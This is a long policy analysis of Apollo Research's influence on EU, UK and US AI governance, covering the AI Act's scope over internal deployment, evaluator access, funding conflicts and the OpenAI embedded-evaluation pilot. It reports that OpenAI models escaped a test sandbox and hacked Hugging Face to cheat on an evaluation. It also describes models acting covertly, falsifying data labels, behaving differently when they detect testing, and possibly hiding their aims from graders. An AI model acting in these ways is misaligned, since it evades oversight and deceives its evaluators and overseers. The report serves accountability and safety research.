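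Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service. Pistillo argues that this exemption ends once the system or model is deployed, even internally. In that case, it would end when the engineers began using the assistant for real work. This conclusion follows if his reading of "own use" is right, but it doesn't independently support that reading.

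It may also be hard to tell when testing ends and real work begins. Anthropic gave staff several versions of Opus 4.6 for "provisional internal use and evaluation" while it was still training the model, which is partly testing and partly deployment. Apollo has changed its account of what falls outside the Act. An older summary excluded a model's main training and the later training that refines it, while a newer version gives only experimentation and planning as examples. The memorandum leaves the exact boundary open.

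### What the Commission and the Code say

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025, partly agree with Apollo. According to the Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines, a company can place a model on the market by using it internally, if the internal process is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights in the EU. An insurer that trained its own model and used it to decide Europeans' claims would probably be covered, even if it never sold the model. The Commission doesn't say whether writing a product's code is "essential" to the product.

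Apollo probably deserves no credit for this guidance. The test comes from Recital 97, which the EU adopted in 2024, and the guidelines appeared five months before Pistillo's memorandum, in which he cites them to support his case. Apollo published *AI Behind Closed Doors* six days before the Commission opened its consultation on the guidelines, and may have responded to the consultation, but the test's wording was already in the Act.

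The guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The AI Office had promised to explain how the duties apply while a company is still developing a model, but Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, found no significant explanation. The AI Office issued more answers in 2026. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* lists open-source models and incident reports among their main topics, but not internal deployment.

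The Code of Practice covers models before release in more detail. Companies that sign its safety chapter must assess systemic risks throughout a model's life, and may continue developing or using a model only if they judge the risks acceptable. The Code defines "use" to include the company's own use. It lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk, and calls for companies to report how they have used a model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models.

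None of this settles the legal question, because a voluntary code can't extend the Act to models the Act doesn't cover. The code is also poor evidence of Apollo's influence, because its March 2025 draft named automated AI research as a source of systemic risk a month before Apollo published its report, as Stix and colleagues themselves noted.

The Code helps most when a company eventually releases its model. The European Commission has explained that stages of a model's development don't count as different models, so the version that staff used first is legally the same model as the one customers get. A model that never leaves the company is much less certain to be covered, even if it helped build a product that the company releases.

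| Facts | Rules on AI systems | Article 55 duties on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Dublin engineers use the assistant | Probably apply, with few duties | Uncertain; depends mainly on Recital 97 |
| No users or output in the EU | Don't apply | Don't apply |
| The company later releases the model in the EU | Apply | Apply; the Code also covers earlier stages |
| The model handles European customers' claims but isn't for sale | Apply | Probably apply under the Commission's guidance |
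| The company builds the model only for scientific experiments | Probably exempt | Probably exempt |

No public guidance, judgment or enforcement decision appears to cite Pistillo's memorandum. A judgment may be a long way off. CADE reports that the AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers only when those discussions fail. Officials could accept or reject Apollo's reading in these discussions without outsiders learning of it.

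### Kwon and Casper's comparison of four frameworks

The closest academic work is Kwon and Casper's *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), which compares the EU's Act and Code with California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed US federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. They agree with Pistillo that most general-purpose models in internal operational use would fall under the EU Act. This shows that other researchers find his argument usable, but it isn't independent confirmation, because they cite his memorandum for the main steps and thank him for his feedback.

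Their own contribution is mainly about what happens after a law applies. They found three kinds of gap across the four frameworks.

- **Unclear scope.** The federal bill defines deployment as giving access outside the developer's custody, so its ban on deploying models that don't comply wouldn't affect purely internal use.
- **Assessments that go out of date.** A company might assess a model in January, then retrain it daily and give it new tools. By March the model could be much more capable, although no single change was large enough to require a new assessment. In the EU, the company itself first judges whether a change is "material".
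- **Lack of information.** Customers and outside researchers can report problems with a public model. A regulator may not know that an internal one exists, and so cannot ask about it.

The last gap would remain even if Apollo won the legal argument. The Act requires companies to notify the Commission of models with systemic risk, but a company that thinks its internal model falls outside the Act won't notify it. The AI Office would then learn of the model only through a whistleblower, an incident or a later release.

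Kwon and Casper also point out that the Code requires a detailed report on a model only when the company places it on the market. They conclude that, for internal models, the AI Office would mostly see a general description of the company's safety procedures. This seems inconsistent with their acceptance of Pistillo's reading, because if internal use counts as placing a model on the market, the detailed report should be due then too. The inconsistency suggests that much depends on what "placing on the market" means, and that a clear statement from the Commission would be useful.

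Apollo discusses making duties depend on what a system does, such as whether the company relies on it for important work or gives it access to sensitive infrastructure. A regulator would have to trust the company's description. A limit on the total computing power used to run a model would be easier to check, but it might cover harmless systems and miss dangerous ones. Either rule would avoid much of the argument over whether an internal tool is research or a product.

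### California's express rule

California's SB 53, signed on 29 September 2025, addresses internal use more directly. It requires large developers to explain how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets round oversight. They must review their assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, and send the state confidential summaries of these assessments every quarter. Kwon and Casper note that the law doesn't define "extensively" and that the state doesn't receive the underlying test data.

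Several of these rules resemble Apollo's proposals of five months earlier, which also included checks before internal use and confidential reports to government. Apollo has said that its research informed legislation on both sides of the Atlantic, and SB 53 is a plausible example. But nothing public connects Apollo to these rules. Pistillo discusses SB 53 without claiming credit for it, and Kwon and Casper, who know Apollo's work well, don't suggest a link.

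The idea also had other sources. METR, the testing group formerly called ARC Evals, warned in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before public release. OpenAI's 2025 safety policy covered significant AI agents that the company deployed only internally. Several US bills from 2023 and 2024, written before Apollo published anything on the subject, included the words "for internal use" in their definitions, according to Apollo's own legal review.

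## Evidence from contracts and funding

Contracts and funding show who depends on whom, even when the advice is private. The EU's AI Office relies on outside specialists for much of its technical work, but Apollo isn't known to be one of them. Apollo relies on donors, investors and the companies whose models it tests. Its closest tie is to OpenAI, and by December 2026 the two were arguing in public over how much an Apollo team could see inside the company.

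### The AI Office's powers and staff

The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the AI Office can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request access to a model. A company that doesn't comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. The evaluation unit had 36 staff. Prović had counted about 33 models above the Act's computing threshold a year earlier, so the unit had roughly one person per model, not counting any new models since then.

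The powers came days after OpenAI confirmed that two of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had broken out of a secure test environment and hacked into the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The models did this to cheat on an evaluation.

The AI Office sent its first formal written requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, had found the AI Office "very cooperative" until then, and took the requests to mean that it now expects companies to have their paperwork ready. The AI Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing and opened a whistleblower tool, which both Apollo and the Code's chairs had wanted.

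In March 2026 the Commission published draft rules on how it would evaluate models. The Act refers to access through a programming interface and other technical means, including source code. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, explains that the draft also listed a model's weights, the infrastructure that runs it and every level of access that a company gives its own employees. Under the draft, the Commission could also make a company switch off any logging it could use to follow the tests.

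Uuk, who leads European policy at the Future of Life Institute, welcomed these provisions but found gaps. The draft set no minimum length for an evaluation and didn't require the Commission to publish the results. It also didn't clearly entitle the Commission to a version of the model without safeguards, which evaluators need to find out the worst the model could do.

### The tender for outside help

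A unit of 36 people can't cover every risk in depth, so the AI Office decided to hire contractors. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* put the value of the tender at €9,080,000, divided into six lots. Lots 1 to 5 each cover one group of risks:

1. chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
2. cyber-attacks
3. loss of control
4. harmful manipulation
5. "sociotechnical" risks, which arise from how people and institutions use AI

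Lot 6 is for software, cloud support and methods for testing AI agents across all of these subjects.

The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, describes similar work for each of the five risk lots, though the amount varies. The contractor first holds workshops with the AI Office to work out how harm could happen and when a model becomes too dangerous. For loss of control, one scenario might be a coding agent that copies itself to an outside server, and the threshold might be how often a model does this without help. The contractor then writes new evaluations, which stay private to the Commission so that companies can't train their models to pass them. The contractor also fits existing public tests into the same framework and drafts a standard procedure and reporting template. It carries out larger studies, such as red-teaming, on request, and regularly briefs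 officials on new models and incidents.

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation founded in 2022, leads the consortium for lot 1. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) lists two partners, SecureBio for biological threats and SaferAI for risk modelling, and three subcontractors, GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp. The work will take three years. FAR.AI will also do red-teaming as a subcontractor on lot 4. It doesn't mention Apollo in connection with either lot.

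Lot 3 would suit Apollo best, but the sources consulted don't make clear who won it or whether Apollo bid. *About Apollo* lists government advice and the OpenAI pilot among the company's activities in 2026, but no Commission contract, which Apollo would have good reason to advertise. The award notice should name the winner, but it wouldn't normally name the losing bidders.

The winner will help the AI Office decide what level of loss-of-control risk is too high, which gives it much more direct influence than commenting on a draft alongside a thousand other participants. But the money is fairly modest. An average lot is worth about €1.5 million, or €500,000 a year if it runs for three years, and several organisations may share it.

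### Who pays Apollo

Apollo Research was funded by donations when it launched in 2023 with eight staff, and it estimated that it was $1.4 million short for its first year. Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, supported it in June 2023 and later recommended a further $2,178,700 for general support.

Apollo Research was also working for governments and companies within a year. It reported its contract with the British institute alongside work for AI companies, including a test of the service that lets OpenAI's customers retrain its models. By November 2025, Apollo generally asked clients to pay "a fair market value", according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), which doesn't say how much any client pays.

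Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* lists 18 published assessments between August 2024 and October 2026, of which 13 are for OpenAI, three for Anthropic and one each for Google and Meta. The list is only a rough substitute for income figures. One large contract could be worth more than several small ones, so OpenAI's share of Apollo's income may be higher or lower than its share of the assessments. But if OpenAI stopped working with Apollo, Apollo would lose most of its published testing work.

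On 20 January 2026 Apollo separated from the charity that had managed its funds and became a public benefit corporation. The main reasons it gave were that demand for its research and testing was growing faster than a nonprofit could easily serve, and that it expected AI safety to become "a large market" that it wanted to help shape (Apollo Research, 2026). An outside firm valued the intellectual property, and the new company bought it from the nonprofit at that price. Apollo had said publicly since 2023 that it might make such a change.

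The investment firm 50Y led Apollo's first funding round. The other investors were Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures, Common Metal, SAIF, Ocean Investment, Progress Fund, Srikar Varadaraj, Sarah Meyohas and Bryan Johnson. Apollo said the round was oversubscribed but didn't say how much it raised. The investment is meant mainly for products, while philanthropy still pays for part of the governance work and some of the research. Apollo's government advisers therefore don't depend entirely on sales, although they work for the same company as people who do.

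Apollo's main safeguard against commercial pressure is to reserve "mission seats" on its board for directors who must be independent of Apollo and its funders, and who have a mandate to put the mission ahead of other considerations. The board had three seats in January 2026, one of them a mission seat, and it will have a second mission seat if it grows to six. In either case mission directors hold a third of the seats, so the other directors can outvote them unless they have a veto, which the announcement doesn't mention. The first mission director, Daniel Kokotajlo, knows the subject well and runs a separate organisation, but he isn't a complete outsider because he was one of Apollo's official advisers in 2024.

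According to Apollo Research's *Reducing the risk of misaligned AI*, Apollo's product, Watcher, monitors coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software with little supervision. Apollo planned to sell its monitoring tools first to the companies furthest ahead in building or using agents, and to adapt them later for a broader market. Some of those first customers could easily be companies whose models Apollo also evaluates.

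### Who gains from outside testing

Apollo's conflict-of-interest policy, published in November 2025, has four rules. Apollo won't accept payment that depends on the result of its work. Beyond the contracts themselves, it won't take grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Staff with a financial interest in a company take no part in evaluating it. Apollo also turns down work that would misrepresent its findings.

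These rules address the most obvious conflicts of interest but not the incentive to win repeat business. A developer doesn't need to make payment conditional on a good result if it can hire a different evaluator next time. The published rules also don't mention product sales. Apollo released them two months before it announced its product team. It described them as only some details of an internal policy, so the full version may cover a customer that buys Watcher and an evaluation in the same year.

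Apollo's income gives it two reasons to bias its advice. It benefits if governments think AI is dangerous enough to require outside testing, and if the developers that hire it are happy with its reports. These incentives don't necessarily cancel out, because Apollo could overstate the risks of AI in general while understating those of a client's model.

Apollo's public record gives some reassurance that it does not just write what its clients want to hear. In May 2025 it reported that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 was more deceptive than any other leading model it had studied. It declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. In September 2026 it found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra behaved well, but added that this was not substantial evidence about the model's alignment. These examples are weaker evidence on whether Apollo overstates the need for its services, because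 refusing to vouch for a model when the test was too limited also supports its case for more access and longer contracts.

Nearly all of Apollo's policy proposals would increase demand for outside evaluators. But it held these views before it had investors, and it had planned to work as an auditor from the start. It also doesn't seem to be counting on a legal mandate. In *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026), Apollo wrote that regulation could make deeper inspections compulsory but that it didn't expect this "in time", so it concentrated on voluntary arrangements.

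The usual reply to the worry about payment is that someone has to do this work and specialists need salaries. Apollo argues that developers' own teams are rushed and have little commercial reason to look for scheming that doesn't show in the product, while an outside group can build the expertise once and use it at several companies. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large developers, also thinks outside assessors can add independence and specialised knowledge, though it considers the field young.

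Although both are interested parties, the argument is reasonable. However, it shows only that evaluators need to be paid, not that the developer has to choose them. The British institute employs its own testers and is publicly funded. A regulator without its own testers could charge developers a fee, pick the evaluator itself and receive the report directly. The evaluator would then have less reason to worry about upsetting the developer. The AI Office's tender works partly this way, except that taxpayers provide the money.

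Apollo's contracts with AI companies could make it harder for the Commission to appoint it as an outside expert. Under the Commission's draft rules, it would first consider any shared ownership, staff or contracts with AI companies over the previous 12 months. Uuk thought this too weak. The European Medicines Agency looks at three years of employment in the industry, and the European Food Safety Authority looks at five years of a wider range of interests. The draft also left out research funding and free computing power, and didn't require experts to declare their interests.

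Uuk proposed that an appointed evaluator should have no current ties to any provider of general-purpose models. People with past ties could still serve without restriction until August 2028, because so few others are qualified. Apollo would not qualify while it tests models for OpenAI. It might have qualified under the Commission's draft, which only required officials to take such contracts into account. A strict rule would protect the Commission from biased experts, but in a field as small as loss of control it could also exclude many of the people who know how to do the tests. The Code raises a similar problem by requiring that a company's outside evaluator not depend on it financially. Apollo would have to disclose more about its income to show that it meets this condition.

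### Why access limits what Apollo can report

Most outside testing has been "black-box", meaning that the evaluator gives a model instructions and sees what it does, much as a customer would, and sometimes can also read its written reasoning. In "white-box" testing, the evaluator can also examine or change the model's internal workings. The distinction matters more now that models often recognise when they are being tested.

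The 2025 training study with OpenAI illustrates the limits of black-box testing. When researchers removed o3's written reasoning about being under evaluation, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such reasoning, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. A black-box tester could have measured only the rates before these changes, because the experiment requires editing the model's reasoning partway through.

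A model's written reasoning doesn't always show that it suspects it is being tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) cites Anthropic's study of its Mythos Preview model. This suspicion appeared in the model's written reasoning 0.8% of the time, but tools that read its internal activity found signs of it 6.5% of the time.

In that paper, written with AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent auditing of AI, Apollo made three requests:

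- Evaluators should get at least the model's raw reasoning, its internal activity, its tools, a version with fewer safeguards and the ability to retrain it.
- If a company can suppress a model's awareness of being tested, outside evaluators should be able to do the same.
- Outside evaluators should have whatever access the company's own testers had, unless the company can show that they don't need it.

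Apollo suggested that EU guidelines could define such access as the "state of the art" under the Code of Practice. The Code already lists several of these items as examples of access a company might provide, so Apollo was asking the AI Office to make them a minimum. Two months earlier, the Commission's draft rules had already included employee-level access for its own evaluations, and Uuk had asked for versions without safeguards in April. If the AI Office adopts this standard, it will be hard to show that the idea came from Apollo.

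Apollo finds its access inadequate, and *Evaluation Awareness*, from the American think tank IAPS, says that Apollo, METR and the US government's testing centre all lack the time and access to test models rigorously. Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra, far short of the Code's 20 business days, and could read the model's reasoning on only two of them. Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but 41–51% of Astra's samples also included a statement that it might be under evaluation. Apollo attached its warning because the falsification rates alone look like an enormous improvement and would badly mislead an official.

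In its earlier assessment of Sol, on 9 July 2026, Apollo reported no evidence that the model posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models it was compared with. Later that month, OpenAI confirmed that Sol had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. The attack doesn't contradict Apollo's finding, because the finding was only a comparison and breaking into a system to cheat on a test isn't necessarily scheming. Still, a regulator who had relied on the assessment would have had no warning.

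Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem in this incident, because it arose much earlier in development. It added that such tests do not show what a model does while only the company's staff are using it, or whether the company's own monitoring works.

Training can also hide evidence. Suppose a model begins, halfway through training, to write about pleasing its graders so that it can keep its own aims. The developer notices and trains it on examples of better reasoning. By the time an outside evaluator receives the finished model, its reasoning looks fine, and the evaluator can't tell whether the model has lost those aims or only stopped writing about them.

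Apollo's July paper proposed three ways to investigate this. Evaluators could test checkpoints (versions of the model saved at different stages of training), inspect the training data, or review a log of each problem the developer noticed and how it responded. Apollo thought this work need not delay a release, since it could take place during training.

Developers could object that their training methods are among their most valuable secrets. Apollo answers that a company can keep large datasets on its own computers and limit what leaves them. It admits that this doesn't work for a secret that fits in a few sentences, because an evaluator can't forget it, and relies on confidentiality agreements for those. It also concedes that nobody yet knows how to test properly for the emergence of scheming, even with perfect access. Developers are reluctant to give evaluators access until there is a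 proven method, which evaluators can't develop without that access. Apollo suggested starting with old training runs, or with a small slice of a recent one.

### The pilot with OpenAI

In September 2026 the heads of leading AI companies promised independent evaluators much broader access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged "employee-like access" on 12 September, after Anthropic had made a similar promise. Apollo welcomed the commitments but warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that they "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies ignored their findings when making decisions.

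On 16 November OpenAI announced its first group of embedded assessors: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research said that six of its staff would work inside OpenAI for four months, with "scoped rules of access". They would look for "subversion", meaning attempts by a model to undermine the methods that OpenAI uses to align and control it or its successors. The pilot is built around four claims that Apollo thinks a developer must be able to make:

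1. Training didn't reward subversion.
2. Strong tests don't provoke it.
3. The model never attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using it.
4. If a model reasoned about subversion, OpenAI would detect it.

Apollo plans two public reports, one on training and one on the other three claims. It had published no findings by 5 December, so the pilot can't yet show whether embedded evaluation works.

The terms give Apollo some real independence. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the main ones in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. If Apollo removes something, it can explain how this weakens the report, which it calls "meta-transparency". This would let a regulator at least see where the gaps were and ask OpenAI to fill them.

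Employees' statements are harder to use. For example, if an engineer tells an evaluator that a monitoring system was off for a week, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, for instance from the system's records. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. Apollo also has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee with a serious concern might well decide not to raise it on those terms.

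Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they could ask to speak to other employees. Mowshowitz welcomed the pilot because nobody had forced OpenAI to run it, but thought it fell well short of what Altman had promised.

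The disagreement was public within three weeks. Alexander Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI was treating the whole assessment as covering only "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access" that the company had intended to give, according to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026). Talks were continuing. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Apollo had said earlier that even the original terms fell below its standard for a credible embedded evaluation.

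Chen's word "initial" may explain part of the dispute. OpenAI titled its account *Our first phase of embedded assessments* and may have intended to widen Apollo's access later. But Apollo has only four months. If it sees one part of one model's training, it might establish that this part didn't reward subversion, but not whether an earlier part did. It would also learn nothing about how the model behaved when OpenAI's engineers used it. Nightingale concluded in a memo that the access was insufficient to assess Apollo's four claims.

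The dispute is some of the best available evidence on Apollo's independence. Apollo publicly criticised the company for which it has done most of its published assessments, when that company could still cut Apollo's access further. Chen's complaint that Apollo was trying to "influence decision making" suggests that the criticism did Apollo some harm.

OpenAI also benefits from having Apollo inside the company. Faisal reports that OpenAI has resisted government-led oversight in the United States, arguing that officials lack the expertise, and has offered outside assessors as an alternative. A successful pilot could therefore weaken the case for the kind of legal powers Apollo recommended to Britain in 2023, and a failed one would strengthen it.

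The AI Office, by contrast, can demand access by law. If the final rules kept the provisions in the March draft, it could require OpenAI to give it the employee-level access that Apollo has been trying to negotiate. It would still need people who know what to look for, either on staff or from a contractor such as the winner of lot 3.

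## Comparative evidence on companies and other advisers

Apollo has four people working on governance, while technology companies have about 890 full-time lobbyists in Brussels. Some companies also reportedly saw late versions of the Code of Practice that other participants did not. Size doesn't fully explain influence, though, because a few other expert groups have had a clearer role in European policy than Apollo, mainly by helping to write the rules or winning contracts to help enforce them.

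### A team of four

Apollo Research lists 36 staff on its website. Only Stix and three researchers work on governance, though Hobbhahn and other technical staff sometimes speak to governments too.

Apollo Research's team has steadily shifted its attention away from Brussels since late 2024, when it planned to turn to internal deployment, Britain and the United States. In May 2026 Apollo listed its governance priorities as loss of control, internal deployment and automated AI research. It expected to spend much of the rest of the year on "AI Handoff", in which people give AI systems significant power to make decisions. It also said it would open an office in Washington in June, citing growing interest from the US government.

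In the update, Apollo announced no new governance work aimed at EU or British policymakers, although the Commission was about to gain its enforcement powers. Apollo may have judged that American officials matter more, since most of the leading developers are American. Its European work may also have continued without being mentioned in a short update.

If the four people on Apollo's team each work 220 days a year, they have 880 working days between them. If they split their time evenly among three subjects and three governments (the EU, Britain and the United States), they would have about 98 days a year for each subject with each government, such as loss of control in the EU. Hiring, management and work for the United Nations would reduce that. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that civil society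 organisations often relied on one or two people, a quarter or half the size of Apollo's team, to follow the whole Code process.

A team this small can't answer every consultation, follow the European standards committee closely and brief 27 national governments. That may be why Apollo appears so little in Britain's parliamentary inquiries. Fundraising also took up its leaders' time, and in December 2024 Apollo reported that this had "meaningfully detracted" from their technical work and management.

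### Apollo in the EU's lobbying records

On 19 April 2024 Apollo met members of the cabinet, or private office, of Margrethe Vestager, then the Commission's executive vice-president for digital policy and competition. The records became public partly because Eberhardt (2025), in *Lobby meeting with Apollo*, asked the Commission for papers on a meeting with the investment firm Apollo Global Management, and the Commission replied that the visitor had been Apollo Research.

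The Commission released a meeting request, minutes, follow-up correspondence and the technical report on GPT-4's insider trading. Vestager's office therefore had the report on Apollo's best-known experiment about seven months before the first draft of the Code. Process-tracing needs documented steps like this one, but the evidence for the next step is missing. Vestager's cabinet didn't write the Code, and she left office soon after the first draft appeared.

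Journalists at Politico had asked for the same papers eight months earlier. Their request (Gennet 2024, in *Meetings*) also covered meetings with AI companies and trade associations. The French AI developer Mistral and the chipmaker Nvidia had met Vestager herself, while Apollo and the German insurance industry's association had met her staff.

The Commission identified Apollo from the EU's Transparency Register, in which lobbying organisations declare their spending and staff. Cabinet members were already supposed to meet only registered organisations, so Apollo was very probably registered by April 2024. The Commission's reply doesn't include what Apollo declares. According to the EU Transparency Register's *IMPORTANT* (2024), the rule has covered heads of unit and more senior managers since January 2025. Apollo could still meet the AI Office's more junior specialists without registering,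 so the register may leave out the conversations where its technical advice would be most useful.

### What technology companies spend

The digital industry spends €151 million a year on lobbying EU institutions, up from €113 million in 2023, according to Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules*. The number of full-time lobbyists rose from 699 to 890 over the same period. LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026) gives newer figures for the largest spenders.

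| Declared annual spending on EU lobbying | 2020 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | €4.25 million | at least €10 million |
| Amazon | €1.75 million | €9 million |
| Apple | €2 million | €8 million |
| Microsoft | €5 million | €7 million |
| 23 biggest technology companies and associations | €46 million | €73 million |

Both sets of figures come from campaign groups that want tighter lobbying rules, but the groups took them from the companies' own declarations. LobbyControl considers the register unreliable. It suspects that some large lobby groups under-report, and it left out 16 organisations because their declared budgets looked implausibly high.

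The 890 lobbyists also work on privacy, competition, copyright and other subjects. If only one in twenty worked on rules for advanced AI models, that would be about 44 lobbyists, or eleven for each member of Apollo's governance team.

They also reported 146 meetings with the Commission and 232 with members of the European Parliament between January and June 2025, according to Digital Watch. AI rules and the Code were frequent subjects. Apple alone had 76 meetings in a year with members of Parliament and senior Commission staff, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple spent $8M lobbying the EU last year and had 76 meetings*. According to an analysis cited by LobbyControl, non-governmental organisations' share of meetings with commissioners' cabinets fell from 22% under the previous Commission to 16% under the present one.

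Companies were also in the majority when the Commission prepared its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law that includes the AI Act. LobbyControl counted 114 companies and nine civil society organisations among the 138 attendees at five workshops.

Moving to Washington won't end this imbalance for Apollo. Eleven technology companies spent $20 million on lobbying there in the first three months of 2026 (Fortune, 2026). They include OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models Apollo tests.

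Spending is a poor measure of influence, because a company threatened by many laws will spend a lot even if it loses. In November 2023, Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* concluded that large technology companies had "largely succeeded" in keeping requirements for foundation models (roughly, what the Act calls general-purpose models) out of the AI Act. A month later, negotiators agreed on binding duties for those models, though the group regards them as badly weakened.

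### Access to the Code's drafters

Most of the roughly 1,000 participants in the Code had little chance to discuss it with the people writing it. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that they submitted written questions in advance and voted on which ones the chairs should answer. They couldn't unmute themselves or comment during meetings, and could react to other speakers only with emojis. Model developers had separate workshops with the chairs, and the reported invitation list included fifteen American companies, nearly half the total. Civil society groups got a dedicated workshop only after the third draft. According to one participant, the organisers told them there that only minor changes were still possible.

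The Commission rejected the criticism. Its spokesperson said that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that everyone had used the same channels (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). The second claim is hard to reconcile with workshops for one group only. There was a reasonable case for the workshops, though, since the companies know how they test their models and would have to do what the Code required. Google complained that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers.

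Corporate Europe Observatory's best evidence that this access mattered concerns discrimination. In confidential papers, Google and Microsoft used identical wording to ask the drafters to move "large-scale, illegal discrimination" from the list of risks that companies must assess to an optional list. The change appeared in the third draft. The papers may not have caused it, since others may have asked for the same thing or the chairs may have had legal reasons. But a specific written request followed by a matching change is better evidence of influence than anything public about Apollo and the Code.

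Loss of control stayed on the compulsory list throughout. Apollo and its allies may have helped keep it there, but the companies may also have cared more about other subjects. A nonprofit employee who took part told Corporate Europe Observatory that companies had resisted outside evaluation, but that this was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright".

Participants sent their last comments in March 2025. In June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that a few leading American companies had since held bilateral meetings and had exclusive access to the latest text. Paul Nemitz had recently retired as a director at the Commission and may well have had good information, though the article argues for a stricter Code and doesn't identify its sources. In the same months, the drafters dropped several provisions that resembled Apollo's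 requests, including AI Office recognition of outside assessors. Company pressure is a plausible reason, but the drafters also added detail on deceptive models during this period, so the companies didn't control everything.

The companies could also refuse to sign the Code. Meta announced in February 2025, months before the final text, that it wouldn't, and a voluntary code without the main developers would have embarrassed the Commission. By contrast, officials could ignore Apollo's advice without any visible loss.

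### Why officials give experts access

The political scientist Pieter Bouwen explained access to EU institutions as an exchange. Officials make technical decisions with limited staff, so they give time to outsiders who supply information they lack. In his account, the Commission mainly wants expert knowledge because it drafts the rules. The European Parliament has more use for information about how a measure would affect a sector across Europe, and national governments want the same information about their own countries.

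This fits Apollo's early success in Britain well. The Taskforce started in 2023 with one specialist in advanced AI, and Apollo offered tests for deception that few others could build. It also fits what happened later. The British institute now has more than 100 technical staff, and Apollo's most visible work for it dates from 2023 and 2024. Apollo had turned some of its attention elsewhere by then, so the institute's growth may not be the only reason Apollo's later work for it was less visible.

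The theory also helps to explain why the companies got more access than Apollo in Brussels. Only OpenAI knows in detail how it trains its models. An outside evaluator that sees a finished model for three days has less to tell officials, so Apollo has a political as well as a scientific reason to want deeper access to developers. Apollo also has little to offer a parliamentarian who wants to know how a rule would affect local employers, which may partly explain its thin record with legislators.

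The meeting with Vestager's office fits Bouwen's theory less well. The file contains a meeting request, so Apollo probably asked for the meeting, and the technical report it supplied was already public. Her staff may have wanted someone to explain the report, or they may have just agreed to a polite request. Bouwen's theory is also about who gets a meeting, and a well-informed visitor can get one without changing the official's mind.

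### GovAI, METR and SaferAI

GovAI, a British organisation that studies how governments and companies should manage AI, had an important advantage over Apollo in the Code process because one of its researchers, Markus Anderljung, helped decide which of the participants' suggestions to accept as a vice-chair. According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), other staff advised the Commission's research service on the scope of the AI Act. GovAI also seconded researchers to Britain's technology department, and former staff and fellows have moved to the AI Security Institute.

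GovAI is much larger than Apollo's governance team. It had 40 full-time staff at the end of 2025 and spent $11.9 million that year, roughly what Meta declares for EU lobbying alone. GovAI thinks expertise inside government is usually "uncomfortably scarce". Bouwen makes the same argument, but GovAI makes it as a supplier of that expertise. It responds partly by training people whom governments can hire, and in 2025 it received 18,000 applications for its three-month fellowships.

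Even so, ministers haven't created the flexible new British regulator for advanced AI that GovAI's researchers proposed, which was broadly what Apollo had suggested in 2023. Former colleagues in government can help an adviser with the details of a policy, but they can't easily persuade reluctant ministers to pass a law.

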